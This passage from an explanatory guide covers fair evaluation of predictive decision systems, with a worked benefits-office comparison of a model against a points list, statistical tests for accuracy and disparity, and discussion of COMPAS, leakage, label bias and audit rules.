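If 87 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 14 predict that he won't, self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 87 × 14) ÷ (101 × 100), or 0.76. An even split gives about 0.5, so the prediction depends on which sample the model happened to be trained on. With random forests trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5.

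Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to take a majority vote of the 101 models and abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level, here 0.75. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of many models, so the voters agree more often and the system abstains less. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points. For the two voting methods, the gaps include only people for whom the system made a prediction.

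| | Average single model | Vote and abstain | Two rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, false positive rate, white and non-white | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult data, miss rate, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, miss rate, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most standard datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a correction. The table only partly supports this. The gaps are small, but voting widened some of them, and the COMPAS and mortgage gaps were already small for the average single model. In the mortgage data, one round of voting cut the miss rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others, so the Hispanic rate went from 7% higher than the rate for others to 50% higher.

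The COMPAS row also doesn't refute ProPublica's findings, because it reports results for models that Cooper and colleagues trained themselves, not for COMPAS. Their models wrongly flagged about 13% of white and 15% of non-white defendants, far fewer than COMPAS did at ProPublica's threshold.

When the system abstains, someone still has to decide the case, and the table leaves this out. With random forests and one round of voting, the system would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS defendants. On the Adult data, the models' error rate was close to 40% for the people on whom the system abstained and 8% for the rest. The system also abstained more often for men. To judge the whole decision system, an assessor would have to include the errors of whoever decides these cases.

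Cooper and colleagues found that error rates by group varied widely between single models trained on the same task. If one model has a five-point gap in error rates between groups, and retraining with a correction produces a two-point gap, the improvement may be due to chance. A suitable baseline is to retrain the model many times without the correction and count how often the gap falls to two points.

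Voting among models is not a reliable fairness correction on its own. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 neural networks on face photographs and chest X-rays and averaged their predictions in groups of ten. In judging whether a face was young or old, averaging raised accuracy by about two percentage points but also widened the gap in selection rates between men and women by about two points. Setting separate decision thresholds for each group reversed most of that widening and kept the gain in accuracy.

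### Why COMPAS is a poor test of a correction

Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS data because of problems in how they were collected. Bao and colleagues had already argued that researchers should stop using data from criminal risk assessments as a general test of fairness methods. Errors in ProPublica's records are only one of their reasons, because every part of such a dataset can be wrong in a way that depends on race. Uneven policing affects both the outcome and the record of past arrests, and selective labels affect the sample. Even the record of race is unreliable, because it is often an officer's impression. One study found the recorded categories inconsistent for everyone except people whom officers recorded as Black.

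Uneven policing can make a fairness correction harmful. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 360 of them in one group and 240 in the other. A perfect model would flag exactly the 400 reoffenders in each group. But if reoffending is measured by arrests, the 40 and 160 reoffenders who escaped arrest would count as false positives, giving the groups false positive rates of 6% and 21%. Adjusting the model to close this gap would make its predictions less accurate.

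Bao and colleagues also criticise how researchers use the data. Some papers treat a high-risk label as the desirable result because the dataset codes it as "positive". Reviewers expect to see familiar datasets, and authors sometimes add an experiment in less than a week to satisfy them. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for general tests. They don't object to studies that examine a risk tool itself and draw on knowledge of the courts that use it.

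Other researchers have accepted the criticism without entirely giving up the COMPAS data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the case "mixed", since the data are fairly recent and drew attention to a real problem. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges that the data lack reliable outcomes but uses them anyway, to compare its method with an earlier one tested on them. This is reasonable for a technical comparison, but it also gives later researchers a reason to keep using the data.

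### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

No correction was clearly best across a broader set of datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets and tested seven corrections, including group thresholds, on 136 combinations of dataset and group, training 5,440 models in total. Many corrections changed a model's accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of methods varied widely between datasets.

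Simson and colleagues tested something different from Cruz and Hardt, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Simson and colleagues applied group thresholds to a logistic regression, not to the most accurate model available, and did not undo the other corrections before comparing them. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh and Cheng, 2024) found that most methods perform about equally well once researchers tune their settings, so testing each method with a single setting can make one look better than the others.

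Several other results favour simple methods. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested corrections on models trained on artificial data designed to protect privacy, and found that adjusting the finished model was most reliable. On images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or outperform specialised fairness methods.

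Group thresholds can also fail. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied them in eight evaluations, from lending to education. They reduced the gap in selection rates in nine of 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of four cases where it had been below five. The thresholds also reduced the other five large gaps when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data not used to train the model. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data to set thresholds from the start. When a gap is already close to zero, a correction has little to remove and may mostly adjust for chance differences.

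Another dispute is over who loses from a correction. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that existing methods often help the disadvantaged group but make results significantly worse for the other group. It proposes correcting predictions only for the disadvantaged group. A lender with money for extra loans could do that, but an office with a fixed number of places could not, because each additional place for one group must come from the other.

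An organisation that buys its model may only be able to adjust the output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a model to predict which students would not finish their programmes, then applied six corrections without changing the model. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities.

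Two of the six corrections, as the researchers implemented them, favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. A summary measure of fairness can improve while more struggling students in some groups go unnoticed. A college can check for this by counting the students in each group who needed help but were not on an adviser's list, before and after the correction.

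## How to run the test, and what can go wrong

An organisation can run this comparison itself if it has cases whose outcomes it knows and can apply both its model and a baseline to them. Many of the possible mistakes come from how it chooses the outcome, the baseline and the groups, so it should write these choices down before it sees any results. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the outcome, and check that it measures what the organisation cares about.
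2. Choose the baselines. These should include random selection, a formula with a few variables and, where possible, the existing process.
3. Choose the groups and the measure of disparity, based on how a mistake affects people.
4. Set the margins: how much better the model must be to justify its cost, and how much wider a disparity is acceptable.
5. Collect cases from a later period than the training data.
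6. Give each method the same capacity, so that both flag the same number of people.
7. Compare the methods on the same people, case by case, and report the uncertainty.
8. Repeat the comparison once the system is in use.

A hypothetical benefits office can investigate 10% of claims. In 2025, it finished building a model with 60 variables and a points list with three. To test them, it draws 2,000 claims at random from spring 2026 and investigates all of them, because using outcomes only from flagged claims would bias the comparison, a problem called selective labels. The investigators don't know which claims either method flagged. They find serious errors in 200 claims.

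Before the test, the office works out that the model costs €30,000 more to run than the points list per 2,000 claims, and that each faulty claim found saves €2,000. The model therefore has to find at least 15 more faulty claims per 2,000 to cover the extra cost. The office also decides that the model may widen the gap between two groups' false positive rates by at most two percentage points.

### Comparing the methods on the same people

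Each method flags 200 claims. The model finds 90 of the faulty ones and the points list finds 80. Random selection would find about 20, so both methods do much better. The table shows how often they find the same claims.

| | Points list found | Points list missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model found | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model missed | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 60 claims that both methods found and the 90 that both missed are no help in deciding which method is better. McNemar's test uses only the 50 claims that one method found and the other missed:

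McNemar statistic = (found by the model only − found by the baseline only)² ÷ (found by the model only + found by the baseline only)

Here the statistic is (30 − 20)² ÷ 50 = 2.0. If the methods were equally good, each of the 50 claims would be equally likely to have been found by either one. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 2.0 is compatible with chance. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

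With ten times as many claims and the same proportions, the split would be 300 to 200 and the statistic would be 20. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 100,000 tests. If the model really has an advantage of this size, the office would need about 7,800 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Investigating only the claims that at least one method flagged, as in the parallel pilot suggested for Amsterdam, would have cost less but would not have given the false positive rates.

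Both methods scored the same people. An analyst who treated the results as two separate samples would overestimate the margin of error for the difference in the share of faulty claims found, at about ten percentage points instead of seven.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) corrects a similar mistake in a test for whether an insurer's pricing variable stands in for race. The test fits two regressions to the same prices, one with race and one without, and measures how much the variable's weight changes. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. The test flagged none of 34 Illinois car insurers with the usual formula and 16 with the corrected one. The data contain quotes for only one type of driver and use the racial make-up of each zip code, so the results illustrate the method but don't prove that any insurer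 discriminated.

### Comparing the disparities

Of the 1,800 sound claims, 600 came from group A and 1,200 from group B. The table gives each group's false positive rate in brackets.

| | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 (10.0%) | 50 (4.2%) | 5.8 points |
| Points list | 45 (7.5%) | 75 (6.3%) | 1.3 points |

The model makes ten fewer wrong flags in total than the points list. But under the model, people in group A with sound claims are 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those in group B, compared with 1.2 times under the points list. Switching to the model would widen the gap between the groups by 4.6 percentage points.

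The uncertainty again depends on how many people both methods wrongly flagged. If that was 30 people in group A and 35 in group B, the 90% confidence interval for the increase in the disparity runs from 2.5 to 6.7 points. If there was no overlap, it runs from 1.4 to 7.8 points. Either way, the office has stronger evidence that the model widens the disparity than evidence that it finds more faulty claims.

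### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

The McNemar statistic of 2.0 shows only that 2,000 claims are too few to tell the two methods apart, not that they are equally good. If "no significant difference" counted as equality, almost any model could pass a fairness test if it were tested on few enough people. Conversely, in a very large test, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

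Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines have the same effect. Unlike an ordinary test, which starts from the assumption that there is no difference, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin, and the data must show that it is smaller. The analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error.

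The procedure has three possible results. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the margin and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. The next table applies these rules to the office's test and to a test ten times as large with the same proportions.

| | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
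| Model's extra finds per 200 faulty claims (2,000 claims tested) | 10 | −2 to 22 | 15 | Insufficient information |
| Model's extra finds per 200 faulty claims (20,000 claims tested) | 10 | 6 to 14 | 15 | Equivalent |
| Widening of the gap, in points (2,000 claims tested) | 4.6 | 2.5 to 6.7 | 2 | Fails |

In the larger test, the model's advantage is statistically significant but too small to justify using the model. With a margin of 25 extra finds, the smaller test would also have shown equivalence. An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can therefore get almost any result, so Huang and Hooker want every such choice fixed before anyone examines the data.

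An equivalence test requires the organisation to show that its disparity is small enough. A regulator that wants to penalise an organisation may instead have to prove that the disparity is too large. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, developed a formal test for this purpose and other tests for early warning. The formal test declares a violation only when there is strong evidence that the disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. The early-warning tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, so an alert is only a reason to investigate further.

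Tang and colleagues applied the tests to the COMPAS data, using the difference in precision between black and white defendants. The formal test showed, with 90% confidence, that the difference was at least 2.5 percentage points. That counts as a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. The flags were more often right for black defendants, so this violation is not the disparity that ProPublica criticised.

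The one-point verdict is less certain than it looks because the calculation treats the precision for white defendants as exactly known. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS flagged only 854 white defendants, so that figure has its own margin of error. Including it reduces the lower bound on the difference to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. At 95% confidence, then, the data no longer show that the difference exceeds one point.

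### When accuracy and disparity point in opposite directions

The benefits office should keep the points list. The test has not shown that the model finds enough extra faulty claims to cover its cost, and the model widens the gap by more than the office allowed. A larger test might settle whether the model covers its cost, but it would be unlikely to reverse the finding about the gap.

The choice would be harder if the model were cheap and had to find only five more faulty claims to cover its cost. In the larger test, it would clearly meet that requirement but still fail on disparity. The office could then report that, for every 2,000 claims, the model finds ten more faulty ones and spares 25 people in group B a needless investigation, but puts 15 more people in group A through one. Statistics cannot determine whether that is acceptable. The office decided that when it set a limit of two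 points, and it should not abandon the limit just because the model is more accurate.

One way to look for a third option is to adjust the model until its gap is no wider than the points list's, and then count its finds again. The simplest adjustment is to set a separate threshold for each group. If the adjusted model finds 86 faulty claims, it still beats the points list without a wider gap. If it finds only 78, the original model's advantage depended entirely on its wider gap.

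If the model instead had the narrower gap but seemed to predict no better than the points list, the office could use an equivalence test to check whether any loss of accuracy was small.

### The wrong outcome

A statistically sound test can still mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this fault in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

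The researchers studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care, since care costs less for patients who can't easily see a doctor, even when they are just as sick.

Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. In the simulation, the share of black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

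Comparing the algorithm with a baseline would not have revealed the problem if both were scored on cost. A simple formula that used last year's spending might have predicted cost nearly as well and ranked black patients just as low. The assessor has to score both methods on a second outcome, such as the number of chronic conditions, and see whether the result changes.

This check doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as outcomes, using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. It reports that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased of the three.

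A poorly chosen outcome also affects which variables belong in the model, because adding a variable can raise measured accuracy while making the model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this in the hospital case. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, so a variable that counts those visits could improve predictions of cost but worsen the ranking by medical need.

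Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that an assessor should settle whether a model predicts the right thing before asking whether it is fair. Their example is the use of rearrest to measure reoffending. In the benefits office, the equivalent check is to have a second investigator judge some of the claims without seeing the first investigator's verdict or the claimant's group. If the two investigators often disagree about what counts as a serious error, the difference between finding 90 and finding 80 may mean very little.

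### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's test score benefits from information that the model would not have in real use. Suppose the office's files record how many letters it sent to each claimant, and staff send more letters once they suspect an error. A model trained on old files would rely heavily on this count, and might identify 150 of the 200 faulty claims in a test on completed files. When a new claim arrives, however, the office hasn't sent any letters, so the count can't help the model identify errors.

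Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They sort the errors into three main types:

- Training and test data are not properly separated. For example, a researcher chooses the variables using all the data, or the same record appears in both sets.
- The model uses a variable that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
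- The test cases differ from those the model is meant for. For example, a study on diagnosing autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, where many political scientists believed that complex models were far better than logistic regression. Of the 12 papers they checked, four claimed that complex models were better, and those four were the only ones with leakage. In one, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with the same kind of problem, and the fourth used variables that were close substitutes for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

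Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", which asks them to justify each step that could cause leakage. For an organisation, the simplest protection is the fifth step of the procedure. Most forms of leakage are impossible if both methods are finished before the test cases arrive and each scores a case using only what its file contains at the time.

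Leakage usually distorts the comparison in favour of the complex model. A model with 60 variables has many more chances to include one that reveals the outcome than a points list with three, which a person can check one by one. An unexpectedly large advantage over a simple baseline is therefore a reason to look for leakage before trusting the result.

### A baseline chosen to lose

The person who builds the model often chooses the baseline too, and has a reason to choose a weak one. If the benefits office's supplier compared the model with a rule based only on age, which found 35 faulty claims, the model's 90 would look like a great success. The baseline can also be weak in less obvious ways, for example if its developer fits it to older data or uses a threshold that flags almost nobody. In the Dutch birth competition, the best model's lead depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

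The best protection against a weak baseline is to ask someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the model to build the baseline from the same training data. An experienced caseworker, for example, may know which three facts matter most. The assessor should report the results for several baselines and base the decision on the strongest one that the organisation could realistically use.

The baseline can also be made to look too good. If someone tries 100 points lists on the test claims and reports the best one, its score will be partly luck (the winner's curse). The baseline, like the model, has to be final before the test begins.

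### Small and missing groups

Small groups make disparities hard to measure. If group A had only 60 sound claims and the model wrongly flagged six, the group's false positive rate would still be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. The office should report this range and call the result undecided rather than leave the group out of the report, which would hide the uncertainty. It can narrow the range by combining several years of data or investigating more claims from the group.

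Organisations often don't know everyone's group, but the office can still calculate how much the missing information could matter. Suppose its records show the following for the 1,800 sound claims.

| | Sound claims | Wrongly flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 540 | 50 |
| Group B | 1,080 | 45 |
| Group unknown | 180 | 15 |

Among people whose group is known, the gap is 5.1 points. If all 15 wrongly flagged people in the last row belong to group A and the other 165 to group B, the gap is 8.1 points. If the 15 belong to group B and the 165 to group A, it is 1.6 points. These are extreme cases, but they show that missing group data for 10% of people can leave the gap quite uncertain, even before allowing for chance.

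Some organisations that lack data on race infer it from names or addresses. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that this biases the estimated disparity, so a larger sample won't correct the bias. Asking a random sample of claimants to state their group voluntarily would give better information, although people who refuse may differ from those who answer.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census data to simulate audits that choose among five ways of building a model. Hiding some people's race and sex during training changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

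The two percentages are not perfectly comparable, because a rerun also drew a different sample of people. Tomar kept everyone's true group for measuring the results, so the study doesn't show how missing data affect a measured disparity, as in the table above. The study mainly shows that a rate in an audit needs a baseline too. Without the 53.8% baseline, a reader would have blamed the missing data for changes that occur anyway.

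In 58.4% of cases, reruns also changed which combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy. An organisation that identifies this group from a single test may therefore focus its efforts on the wrong people.

### Many comparisons

An assessor who tests 20 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Testing several measures of disparity raises that chance further. Choosing one main measure in advance helps, but an assessor still has good reason to look at many groups.

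Tang and colleagues use a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. Each group has a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no violation. The analyst lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With 20 groups and a 5% limit overall, the limit is 5% × 1/20, or 0.0025, for the first, 0.005 for the second, 0.0075 for the third, and so on. The analyst finds the last p-value on the list that is below its limit, then flags that group and every group before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and none of the rest is below its limit, the analyst flags the first two groups. Without the correction, the third would also have been flagged, because 0.03 is below 5%.

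Tang and colleagues prove that this works with their formal test when no person belongs to more than one group, so the proof doesn't cover an audit that tests women, black people and black women separately. This method doesn't work with their early-warning tests. In simulations of 26 groups whose disparity was exactly at the tolerance, the formal test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the most sensitive early-warning test did so in 85% to 90%.

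### Testing again while the system is in use

Results from a test on spring 2026 claims may not hold in 2027 if the rules, the economy or the applicants have changed. The office should keep scoring claims with the points list after it adopts a model, and keep investigating a small random sample. Otherwise it will lose its comparison group, as Amsterdam did.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the office runs an ordinary test every month on new claims, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Adding each month's claims to the earlier ones and stopping at the first significant result also raises the risk. A sequential test avoids this problem because its stopping rules account for repeated looks at the data.

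*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for outside auditors who can see a system's decisions but not its workings. After each new case, the auditor compares two explanations of the results so far: the best-fitting one in which the disparity is above the tolerance, and the best-fitting one in which it is not. The auditor declares a violation if the first fits 16 times as well as the second, and compliance if the second fits about five times as well as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, the audit is inconclusive.

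Tests of the audit on models that predict income allowed a gap of five percentage points between the selection rates for men and women. When the actual gap was about 17 points, the audit found the violation every time, after about 200 cases on average. When the gap was about nine points, the audit took around 2,400 cases and found the violation in 70% to 75% of runs. The other runs were inconclusive.

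When the gap among people who really had high incomes was about eight points, 70% to 80% of audits were inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that an ordinary audit using all 3,362 available cases was right every time, but it could hardly have been wrong, because they defined the correct answer by the gap in those same cases. They also say that the stopping rules don't guarantee exact error rates.

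Sequential audits are therefore most useful for finding large disparities quickly. An office that finds one in its first 200 cases can stop the system months earlier than planned. If the disparity is close to the tolerance, the office will still need roughly as much data as before.

### What to publish

A reader who sees only the final percentages can't tell whether the organisation followed the procedure. Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things, which cover three questions:

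- What did the audit compare? The report lists every method considered, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that made identical predictions.
- How reliable is the comparison? It states how much the results change when the audit is rerun, how many people's groups are unknown, and whether some groups are more likely to be missing than others.
- Who bears the cost? It gives disparities for combined groups such as black women, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often the identity of that group changes between reruns.

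The last set matters because a correction can close a gap by making predictions worse for everyone. In Tomar's study, setting group thresholds to equalise error rates cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off group. Reporting only the smaller gap would have made the correction look like an improvement.

The list leaves out the baseline that the benefits office's decision depends on. The office should also publish the points list, both methods' results on the same claims, and the margins it set beforehand. Anyone could then see that the model found ten more faulty claims and widened the gap by 4.6 points.

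### Questionnaires

Many bias assessments involve no comparison, and some involve no data. *Algorithmic bias risk management Methodology* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method of this kind for Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. An organisation forms a working group and fills in a spreadsheet. The group describes the system, its goals and the people it affects, then lists its uses.

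Next, the group writes 10 to 30 short threat scenarios, each stating how an event could cause a specific harm. Every member scores the impact and likelihood of each scenario, preferably in private so that the first score doesn't influence the others. The group agrees on a final score for each scenario, proposes remedies for the significant threats, and scores those threats again as if the remedies were in place. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then decides whether to use, change or withdraw the system.

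An organisation can use this approach before building anything, when changes are cheapest. It can also use it to identify harms that don't appear in error rates, such as a "high risk" label discouraging a pupil.

Its weakness is that the scores are opinions. It only recommends testing the system for bias where that seems feasible, and no step compares the system with a simpler alternative. A working group at the benefits office might rate wrong flags in group A as likely and serious for both the model and the points list. The group would have no way of knowing that one gap is 5.8 points and the other 1.3.

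The two approaches work best together. The questionnaire can help an organisation choose the outcome, the groups and the measure of disparity, and the test can replace guesses about likelihood with counts. The Estonian spreadsheet already has a place for the system's goals and how to measure them, so the organisation could enter the baseline and margins there.

Health researchers have produced similar checklists. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check of whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, which would have exposed the fault in the hospital algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that, despite such checklists, there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing models in use.

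Coston, Kawakami and colleagues add that checklists often assume an organisation will use the system once it has ticked every box. They would first ask whether a model is appropriate at all. Comparing the model with a baseline helps answer that question because it may show that the organisation doesn't need the model.

### Rules that require a comparison

Current rules mostly require an organisation to examine its own system, but not to test an alternative on the same cases. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, which is part of the procedure above, but it doesn't require a simpler baseline. New York City's hiring audits compare only groups of applicants. Since 2019, Canada has required its government agencies to assess the impact of their algorithms, according to Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, but these assessments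 need not include a rival method. The insurance rules in Colorado and New York State that Huang and Hooker describe cover differences in price between groups.

American discrimination law comes closer, but whether a less discriminatory alternative existed usually matters only after someone has sued, and federal agencies have withdrawn much of their support for such cases. New Jersey's rule may go further. Mortgage lenders challenging it say it makes a lender prove that no such alternative existed.

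A future rule could require a comparison in advance, but its wording would matter. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could be read as complying with the official standard, yet none fully achieved its aims. For example, the standard was meant to limit laboratories to using the software in conditions where it had worked well, but the audits set no such limits. Jin and colleagues blame the standard's undefined terms and its vague instructions to "address" or "consider" a problem.

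A rule that told organisations to "consider simpler alternatives" would invite the same response. An organisation could comply by stating that it had considered a points list and preferred its model. To be useful, the rule would have to name the kind of baseline, require both methods to flag the same number of people in the same later cases, and make the organisation publish each method's errors by group.
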